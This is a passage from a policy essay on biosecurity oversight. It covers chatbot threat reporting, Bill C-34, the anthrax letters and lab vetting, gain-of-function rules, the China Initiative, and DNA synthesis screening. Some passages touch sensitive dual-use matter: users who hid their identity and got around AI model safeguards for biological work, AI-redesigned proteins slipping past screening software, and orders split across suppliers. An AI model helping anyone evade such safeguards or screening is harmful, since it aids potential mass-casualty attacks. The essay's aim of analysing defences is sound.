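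No one has measured this effect for chatbots. People read fewer Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures, but psychotherapy is a closer comparison. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, and many states adopted similar duties. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states with different rules and found in 2014 that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped talking about violence, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One study can't settle the question, since states differ in many other ways, but it is a good reason not to assume that more warnings always mean fewer deaths.

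A narrow duty would probably do the most good for the least harm. It would apply only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the user poses a credible risk of killing someone, and it would drop the requirement that the attack be imminent. The referral could go to a team that includes mental health staff, so that the first person to visit the user need not be an armed officer. Companies would still control the reviewers, however, and might discourage them from recording a conclusion that triggers the duty. A regulator would therefore need to inspect some of the dismissed cases.

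### Canada's bill

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, is mostly in line with Geist's view. Geist (2026) explains in *Everything All At Once* that companies would not have to report anyone, but would have to disclose any criteria they have for contacting the police and how often they do so. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*.

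The crisis service is a sensible idea for someone who is distressed and undecided, but it would not stop a determined attacker, who could close the chat window or claim to be writing a story.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked the duty to report that the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes the opposite criticism, arguing that companies will treat the disclosure rule as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats, giving police conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. That could happen, since no company will want to publish a count of zero notifications after another shooting. Having to publish how many referrals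 turned out to be mistaken would discourage this, but the provisions Geist describes require only the number of notifications and their circumstances.

Officials said the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. The regulator would then be in place around the end of 2028. The bill also requires a review after five years to consider whether companies should have to notify the police, so Canada may not decide this until the 2030s.

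## Oversight of dangerous biology and the people who do it

Scientists who work with deadly germs are a much smaller group than ChatGPT's users, and a far larger share of them could carry out a biological attack, so flags about them should be right more often. The US government checks the people who handle the most dangerous germs and reviews experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. The checks on people became much stricter after somebody sent anthrax through the post in 2001. The FBI eventually blamed an army scientist, which made the attack a case of insider threat, meaning danger from someone with authorised access.

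### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, at least five envelopes of anthrax spores went to two US senators and several media organisations. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had kept since the 1980s, although the notes in the envelopes read like the work of Islamist terrorists. Investigators spent seven years on the case and considered more than 1,000 possible suspects.

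Steven Hatfill, the first scientist to attract public suspicion, was innocent. He had worked at Fort Detrick, seemed to know how to spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic Cipro in 2001. Each fact had a harmless explanation. For example, biodefence staff often wrote attack scenarios for training, and Hatfill took Cipro for a persistent infection. Investigators cleared him after genetic tests traced the spores to a flask he never had access to. The government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

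Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, had created the contents of that flask and looked after it. Investigators examined everyone else with access to it and concluded that Ivins had mailed the letters alone. Their evidence included his suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could ask a grand jury to indict him, so no court tested the case.

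A National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the mailed spores came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The spores were consistent with those in Ivins's flask but might have come from elsewhere. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported that some of his colleagues still defended his innocence.

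### The warning signs in Ivins's record

After Ivins died, a federal judge authorised a group of experts, mostly psychiatrists, to study his medical records. This Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel concluded that he already had a long history of mental illness when the army laboratory hired him in 1980, according to CBS News' *Panel*. About a year before that, he had revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist. He left his psychiatric history off his medical forms but gave her name on disclosure forms, and background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel thought he would have lost his security clearance, and with it his access to anthrax, if they had learned what she knew.

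Other people missed chances too. The panel's findings, which Lake (2012) posted on a blog about the case, show that Ivins had signed several waivers, so privacy law was not the obstacle. Many of the clinicians who treated him before 2001 did not know he had a clearance and would have advised against it. But the psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008 thought he should keep full access to anthrax, even after recommending that a hospital detain him as suicidal and homicidal. In his last months at work, colleagues noticed his decline, including a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report it.

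The panel was not a neutral judge of whether Ivins was guilty. Its chairman had advised the FBI during the investigation, and a commentary in The Hospitalist noted that ethical guidelines for psychologists caution against such double roles. The panel also studied Ivins's past after the FBI had named him as a murderer, which invites hindsight bias, and it did not count the scientists with similar psychiatric histories who never hurt anyone. Still, whether or not Ivins later sent the letters, investigators should have phoned the psychiatrist he had named, because a background check is meant to find such information.

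### Who may handle the most dangerous germs

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates "select agents", germs and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Before 2001 its rules mainly covered shipping. A 2002 law extended them to every laboratory that possesses or uses these agents. Anyone who needs unescorted access must pass a security risk assessment, which NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) describes. (NSABB is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group that advises the US government.)

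Applicants provide fingerprints and answer questions about crimes, drug use and mental health. Officials then search federal databases for criminal records, links to terrorism and immigration problems. The law bars several groups, including:

- people with a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- unlawful drug users
- people whom the authorities have committed to a mental institution
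- nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

The FBI receives an automatic alert when police arrest and fingerprint someone with approval. By 2009 the FBI was also rechecking names about every six months. Approval lasted five years at that time and now lasts three.

The assessment mostly looks for specific disqualifying facts rather than producing a risk score, so a scientist who fails can find out why and appeal. But it would probably have approved Ivins in 2001, because at that time he had never been convicted of a crime or committed to an institution.

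### Should every laboratory vet its staff like a nuclear site?

Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes screen and monitor their staff much more closely. Their personnel reliability programmes can include interviews with referees, psychological tests, drug tests, lie detectors, credit checks and continuing supervision. In 2009 NSABB considered requiring such a programme at every laboratory with select agents, and advised against it.

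NSABB's best argument was that nobody had good evidence that these methods could identify an attacker. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but it thought detecting malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" because staff range from graduate students to tenured professors, whose finances differ for ordinary reasons. Insider attacks are also so rare that most of the scientists flagged by even a fairly good test would be harmless.

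NSABB also pointed out that germs are harder to guard than plutonium. Most select agents exist in nature, and a scientist can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so an inventory may not reveal a theft. Heavy vetting could drive talented young researchers into other fields and push the research into countries with weaker rules. It could also increase the insider threat by isolating the scientists who remain.

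Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the security risk assessment, which NSABB took as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people. This was a weaker argument, because a check that missed most unsuitable people would produce the same figure. NSABB also gave its advice without a briefing on what the anthrax investigation, the most relevant case, had revealed about personnel reliability.

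NSABB relied on attentive managers and colleagues to report worrying behaviour, rather than on formal tests. Colleagues do notice things that databases don't record. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) also notes that people accused or convicted in several major spying and terrorism cases had already passed screening, which is a good reason to keep monitoring people after they are hired. But this only works if colleagues are willing to report their concerns, and Ivins's colleagues were not.

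The government later compromised. Since 2012 it has placed the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and plague, in a group called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also train staff on insider threats and give them a way to report their own problems or a colleague's. Each laboratory decides much of how it does this, so an army laboratory can be far stricter than a university.

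Reserving the most intrusive checks for the few agents that could do the most damage is a reasonable compromise. But scientists who are afraid of losing their jobs may hide depression or avoid treatment. Laboratories can reduce that fear by making a temporary loss of access routine and easy to reverse. We don't know whether the Tier 1 checks have ever stopped an attack.

### Reviewing experiments

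Vetting does not stop an honest scientist from publishing results that a murderer could use. NSABB calls such work "dual use research of concern", meaning research that one can reasonably expect to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or the like.

The best-known example dates from 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NSABB first asked journals to leave out key details, then supported publishing revised papers. By then the viruses already existed and many people knew roughly how the teams had made them. Review is much more useful before an experiment starts, when a funder has the most power because it can refuse to pay.

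From 2012 the government required special oversight of seven types of experiment with any of 15 listed agents. In 2017 it added a stricter review for work that might create a worse pandemic pathogen. By January 2023 only three lines of research, all on influenza, had gone through that review, according to WFDD (2023). Reason (2025) reports that the review panel let almost everything it reviewed go ahead without changes.

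An official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, said that very few proposals were risky enough to need the extra review. Critics suspected that agencies were sending too few because they wanted to fund the research. The low number fits both explanations, but independent experts could have settled the question by reading a sample of the proposals that agencies had not sent.

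### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy that would have put more studies through special review, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a germ new properties that make it more dangerous.

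In June 2025, NIH gave scientists 13 days to report any affected work, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that funders paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. The replacement policy was due in early September 2025, but the White House did not approve it until 20 July 2026.

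The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that either aim at one of seven outcomes or have a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a germ deadlier or more contagious, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, letting it infect new species, and recreating an extinct germ such as the 1918 influenza virus. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might escape the defences of ordinary living things.

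Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can still receive money after a review:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or could become so.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee of at least five people at their institution weigh the risks and benefits. They also plan changes to the experiment to prevent the dangerous outcome.
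3. The funding agency checks the declaration and sends the case to a single government review board.
4. The board makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides whether to fund the project.

If dangerous results appear later, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

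The single board is an improvement on letting each agency decide which of its own projects need a tougher review. The first step still relies on scientists' honesty, but the board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of their declarations that a project is harmless. As an invented example, suppose that scientists declare 20,000 proposals harmless, and auditors read 5,000 of them and find five that should have gone to the board. The auditors can estimate that about 20 slipped through in total. Police looking for terrorists cannot estimate their misses this way. The board should audit enough proposals every year to publish such an estimate, which the policy permits but does not require.

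An audit will not catch someone who proposes a harmless study and secretly does something else. The policy also mainly restricts federal money, so a company that takes none can ignore it. Officials say they would need a new law to stop such research everywhere. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in November that a working group is exploring what to do about privately funded work.

The new system is not yet fully in force. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to send guidance to institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review system are in place. NIH is also working on a separate biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards but reduce administrative requirements for low-risk research, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

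### Can AI find dangerous research?

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened about 52,000 papers on bioRxiv, a site where biologists share research before journals review it. They combined a keyword search with a language model that scored each paper's metadata against categories from government oversight rules. Anyone can copy a paper once it is on bioRxiv, but a board could use a similar tool earlier, to choose which proposals to audit. A tool that checks only metadata would still miss a dangerous step described only in the methods.

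The 2026 policy addresses AI mainly because biologists might use it to design dangerous germs. It does not require AI screening of proposals. Funding purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a foreign organisation or person on a government list, but making the designed germ falls under the rules. The White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology.

AI companies have begun to flag research themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of biological misuse of its models, three of them involving viruses. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* describes how scientists disagreed about them. People with a security background tended to see the cases as a serious warning, while the biologist Kristian Andersen called the work just basic research. One professor worried that a company could decide which research was too dangerous and "just shut it down".

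Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments, replies that in all five cases the users tried to hide their identity and get around the safeguards. Such behavior is a better reason for suspicion than their research topic. But the professor also has a point, because a scientist whom a company mistakenly cuts off should be able to appeal to someone outside it.

### Academic freedom and cost

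Defenders of academic freedom argue that scientists should choose their own questions and publish what they find, because nobody can predict which discoveries will matter. Officials with the power to stop research could also use it against work that is merely unpopular or embarrassing. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the 2026 policy is "intended to put a chill" on research that has anything to do with infectious diseases (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

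Tuberculosis research shows why the breadth matters. The disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so scientists questioned why the government had paused so much research on it. A laboratory that exposes the bacteria to a new antibiotic, to learn how resistance develops, may produce resistant bacteria. Producing them is one of the seven outcomes, though the experiment could help doctors keep the antibiotic working. Under the policy, reviewers should weigh such benefits, but it gives no rule for doing so.

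Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon that officials could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. The policy's vagueness is partly deliberate, because earlier policies relied more on lists of germs, and a list cannot include a germ that nobody has made yet. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, praises the new policy for covering grey areas that no list could.

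The policy will require paperwork for thousands of harmless projects. Institutions have to evaluate all their life sciences research, train staff every year and monitor some work that the government does not fund, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. A false declaration could lead to a fraud case under the False Claims Act. A university that might lose five years of funding has good reason to discourage a borderline study, even if the review board would have approved it.

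Defenders can answer that academic freedom has never included a right to endanger other people. Ethics committees already stop experiments that would put volunteers at too much risk, and a pandemic would kill people who never agreed to take part. This argument is convincing for experiments like the ferret studies, but its strength depends on how likely an accident is. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby estimated in 2014 that one laboratory working for a year on a deadly, contagious flu virus would cause an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that accidents leading to onward transmission would happen less than once in 33 billion years of such work.

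Experts disagree too much to settle the matter by calculation. But the possible harm from making a pandemic virus more contagious is so large, and such experiments are so few, that banning most of them sacrifices relatively little. The same reasoning does not justify pausing about 20 tuberculosis projects. A narrower ban, with quick written answers for scientists who are unsure whether it applies, would protect much more of the useful work with little loss of safety.

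### The China Initiative

Monitoring of researchers can also fall on one ethnic group. The US Department of Justice started the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter spying and trade secret theft that benefited China. The initiative was not aimed at catastrophic misuse, but it shows what can happen when investigators treat scientists' foreign connections as warning signs.

Prosecutors accused most of the academics they charged under the China Initiative of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from universities and grant agencies, not of spying. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that 130 of the 148 people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the 148 had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by then, though some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad.

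Several of the academic cases failed. FBI agents followed Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for almost two years without finding evidence that he was a spy. Prosecutors then charged him with hiding his ties to a Chinese university, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after arresting him. Other prosecutions succeeded, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent. A jury convicted him of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

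The fear spread far beyond the people who were charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022, and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. In a separate 2021 survey by Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li, about half of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12% of scientists who were not of Chinese descent.

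Scientists who think about leaving may not leave, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey. But Xie and colleagues also tracked the institutions that scientists listed on their papers. More than 1,400 US-trained scientists of Chinese descent switched from an American institution to a Chinese one in 2021, about 22% more than the year before. The pandemic, anti-Asian violence and better jobs in China probably contributed, so the initiative cannot account for all of the increase. Even so, the initiative, which was meant to keep American research from reaching China, may have led some of these scientists to move there.

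The Department of Justice defended the initiative as a response to a real threat, saying that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. When Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022, he said that prosecutors had brought the cases because of genuine national security concerns and that he had found no sign of racial bias. But he conceded that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

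The 80% figure is a good reason to investigate Chinese government operations, but not to suspect a scientist for being Chinese. Almost no scientists with Chinese heritage would be spies, even if every spy had Chinese heritage. Using invented numbers, if 50 out of 100,000 such scientists were spying, suspecting all of them would be wrong 1,999 times out of 2,000. Olsen's finding concerned the department's own decisions, but bias can enter earlier, when a university or an FBI agent chooses whose travel and emails to examine.

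The 2026 biology policy could repeat part of this mistake. It bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and for research abroad by listed institutions or individuals. Agencies must check the names and affiliations of each project's key staff. Place and affiliation are more defensible grounds for these rules than ancestry, but a cautious university could still hire fewer Chinese scientists to avoid trouble. Agencies could discourage this by letting researchers correct honest omissions without punishment, and by publishing how many people of each ethnic group they investigate and how many of them had done anything wrong.

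## Screening of DNA orders and customers

Suspecting scientists because of their links to China worked badly, partly because a person's background reveals little about what they intend to do. An order for synthetic DNA reveals much more, because the customer sends the supplier the exact genetic sequence to make. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests. But skilled scientists can also use it to rebuild some viruses from their published genomes without a sample, and so could a murderer with the same skills.

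### Why DNA is a good place to check

Almost every way of engineering a pandemic germ requires synthetic DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA screening, wrote this strategy for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They compared DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

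They have an interest in that conclusion, but their reasons are convincing. Only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Sellers can also learn from the order itself, because software can tell a piece of smallpox from the gene for a fluorescent protein. The sale of a pipette gives the seller no such information, because a pipette is as useful for studying yeast as for growing plague.

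DNA screening does little against people who already have a germ. The anthrax letters contained a strain that laboratories had in stock, so no DNA supplier would have seen an order. The strategy accepts that securing stocks of live germs is about as important as screening DNA orders.

### What happens to an order

Suppose that a university researcher wants a gene from the Ebola virus to develop a vaccine. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026), Epstein, Williams and Sharkey describe the usual steps:

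1. Software compares the order with databases of known sequences. Different stretches of DNA can carry instructions for the same protein, so the software also translates the order into protein and compares that.
2. If the order matches a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help make a germ or toxin dangerous, an expert reviews the match.
3. The supplier checks every customer's identity. For a sequence of concern, it also checks whether the researcher has a legitimate use for it. Warning signs include a purpose that does not fit the customer's job, or odd payment or delivery arrangements.
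4. The supplier then fills the order or refuses it. If it still has serious doubts, it contacts the FBI. It keeps a record of the order for several years.

The researcher would probably get the gene, because many people who order such sequences have good reasons. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, built a synthetic version of Ebola to test treatments.

The two checks work well together because they use different evidence. Suppose that ten of every million orders come from would-be attackers, and that the software flags nine of those and 1% of the rest. About one flag in 1,100 is correct. If the customer check then rejects eight of the nine flagged attackers and 2% of the flagged harmless customers, about one refusal in 26 is correct. That rate could easily be good enough, because a mistaken refusal usually delays an experiment rather than leading to an arrest.

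These numbers are invented, because suppliers rarely publish how many orders match or how many they refuse. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate the real system's precision.

Most of the expense of screening comes from checking customers, because several tools for comparing sequences are free. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price of a customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

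A British analysis estimated that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. The benefits come from preventing pandemics, and nobody knows how likely those are. But screening would still save more than it cost unless the analysis overestimated the benefits by a factor of 3.5 or more.

### Two decades of voluntary screening

In 2002, Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Virologists already had good reason to think this was possible, but Wimmer said he meant it as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without obtaining the germ. Some DNA suppliers checked orders against lists of dangerous germs, but many did not. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian invented a company and ordered a tiny fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

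The industry disagreed about how thorough screening should be. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed comparing orders automatically with a preselected list, without human review. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics thought it was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November they joined three competitors in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen every order and have an expert review the matches.

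In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance asking suppliers to detect dangerous sequences as short as 200 letters of genetic code. A 2023 revision cut this to 50 letters and added dangerous sequences from germs that the government did not regulate.

Voluntary screening left large gaps. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues asked 38 suppliers for disguised DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 were willing to provide it. The consortium called the test misleading, saying that its members had screened the orders correctly and that the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories. The objection is reasonable, since a supplier might trust MIT with a sequence it would not send to a stranger. But staff at Sentinel Bio had a short piece of Ebola DNA sent to their shared office without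 being asked any questions, and they say that several unpublished tests also found screening inadequate.

Competition between suppliers helps explain the gaps in screening. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that screen sometimes turn away revenue, which a less careful competitor can then collect. He wants the government to regulate his industry.

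### The 2026 federal policy

The White House first tried to make screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. Its framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers only had to declare that they did. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to replace the framework by August, in the same order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

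The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the software and the suppliers, so suppliers will no longer be able to simply attest that they comply.

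The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work before the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the rules do not apply to benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy those back.

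Its biggest limitation is that it does not cover privately funded companies, laboratories or individuals. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded researchers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen.

### How much does partial coverage help?

Sentinel Bio argues that screening can work even if some suppliers refuse to take part. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. This was because thieves could not tell which cars were safe to steal. Similarly, an attacker who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks being caught with every order.

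The charity's model follows an attacker who may try again after a refusal. A simplified version needs only three quantities. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders that those suppliers stop, and *g* the chance that a stopped attacker gives up or police catch them. If the attacker picks a supplier at random each time, the chance that they eventually get the DNA is

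$$\frac{1-ce}{1-ce(1-g)}$$

The table uses invented values of 90% for *e* and 50% for *g*.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Screening helps little if only a few suppliers do it, and Sentinel Bio aims for 80% coverage by 2030. Reporting matters as much as coverage, because if a refusal had no consequences (*g* = 0), a persistent attacker would eventually succeed unless screening were perfect.

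The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot identify the suppliers that do not screen. Sentinel Bio therefore warns against publishing lists of suppliers that do screen. The federal policy makes it difficult to keep such lists private, because a very large number of researchers will need to know which suppliers have a certificate. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely solve the problem, because no supplier in the country could legally sell without screening.

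### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, proposed such a law, S.3741, in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would cover anyone, including foreign companies, who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who makes or resells the machines that synthesize it. It would apply whether or not the customer has federal funding.

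The Department of Commerce would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. Suppliers would screen orders against a government list and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. They could offer universities and other established institutions a faster check, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

Auditors would examine suppliers' work and send them fake dangerous orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The Attorney General could also sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and organisations for up to $750,000.

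The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the bill after its introduction. A related bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 10197, went to a committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law when NTI urged Congress in November to combine them and pass the result early in its next term. If the bills have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will expire and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

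### Comparing orders without reading them

An attacker might split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that no single order looked alarming. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearing house that would look for related orders at different companies. But suppliers do not want to show competitors or the government what their customers are developing, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help attackers.

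S.3741 would require a "privacy-preserving" way for suppliers to submit potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, which the government or an independent organisation could run. Cryptography makes this feasible. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped found, already compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list.

One method works like this. The supplier converts a fragment of the order, *x*, into a number, *H*(*x*), and disguises it by raising it to a secret random power, *r*. The screening service raises the result to its own secret power, *k*, and sends it back. The supplier then removes *r*:

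$$\left(\left(H(x)^{r}\right)^{k}\right)^{1/r} = H(x)^{k}$$

The service has already converted every fragment on its list in the same way, so a dangerous fragment in the order produces the same number as its copy on the list. The conversion is very hard to reverse, so the service does not learn what the customer ordered, and the supplier cannot read the list.

Suppliers could use the same kind of code to compare their orders with each other. The clearing house would still need a way to tell that two orders came from the same person, who might have used different names. Investigating a real match would require somebody to reveal the customer's identity.

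### The EU and the UK

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe British guidance that is still voluntary and a proposed EU law that resembles S.3741.

| | Who has to screen | How governments enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers | NIST tests; loss of research funding | In full force from October 2027 |
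| S.3741 | Everyone selling synthetic DNA or the machines in the US | Audits, surprise tests, penalties of up to $750,000 | Not enacted |
| EU Biotech Act | Everyone selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits by member states, fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK guidance | Nobody, but the government asks all suppliers to | None | In place since October 2024 |

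The EU's fines would deter large suppliers much more than the American penalties would. A company with $200 million in revenue could owe $10 million, more than 13 times the American maximum. For a company with revenue below $15 million, the American penalty could be higher.

Under the British guidance, suppliers should have customers update their details every 18 months, and both suppliers and customers should keep records of dangerous sequences. The UK's 2025 biological security strategy made compulsory screening a priority, according to IFP.

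China has more suppliers than any other country but no national screening rules. Some of its largest companies, including BGI, do belong to the industry consortium. American rules can influence foreign suppliers because US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. One German supplier that spoke to IFP adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

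### Sequences that AI has redesigned

Software that looks for known sequences can miss unfamiliar ones. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The screening software's developers updated it before the paper was published, and it then missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences (Franz 2026, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*).

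A redesigned protein may no longer work. When researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had altered in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. But AI design tools have improved since then, so some developers are building software that predicts what a sequence does as well as checking what it resembles.

Even Sentinel Bio now has some doubts about screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) acknowledge that AI agents and new laboratory methods have already weakened current screening. They remain optimistic about better tools but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective.

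Some scientists doubt that the threat was ever large. They argue that screening is mostly for show, because building a virus requires practical skill that nobody can order online. As IFP acknowledges, no one is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. In an eight-week laboratory trial of 153 novices, which Sentinel Bio helped to fund, access to AI models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus. Novices with access still did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, and the models have become much more capable since. Screening is therefore still needed, though the lack of practical skill is a reason to keep it cheap and quick.

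### Watching materials instead of people

Screening DNA orders attracts much less opposition than scoring people. A June 2026 open letter to Congress called it one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter. These AI executives were partly recommending rules for another industry, since the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. But leaders of American DNA companies signed too, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the letter's organisers.

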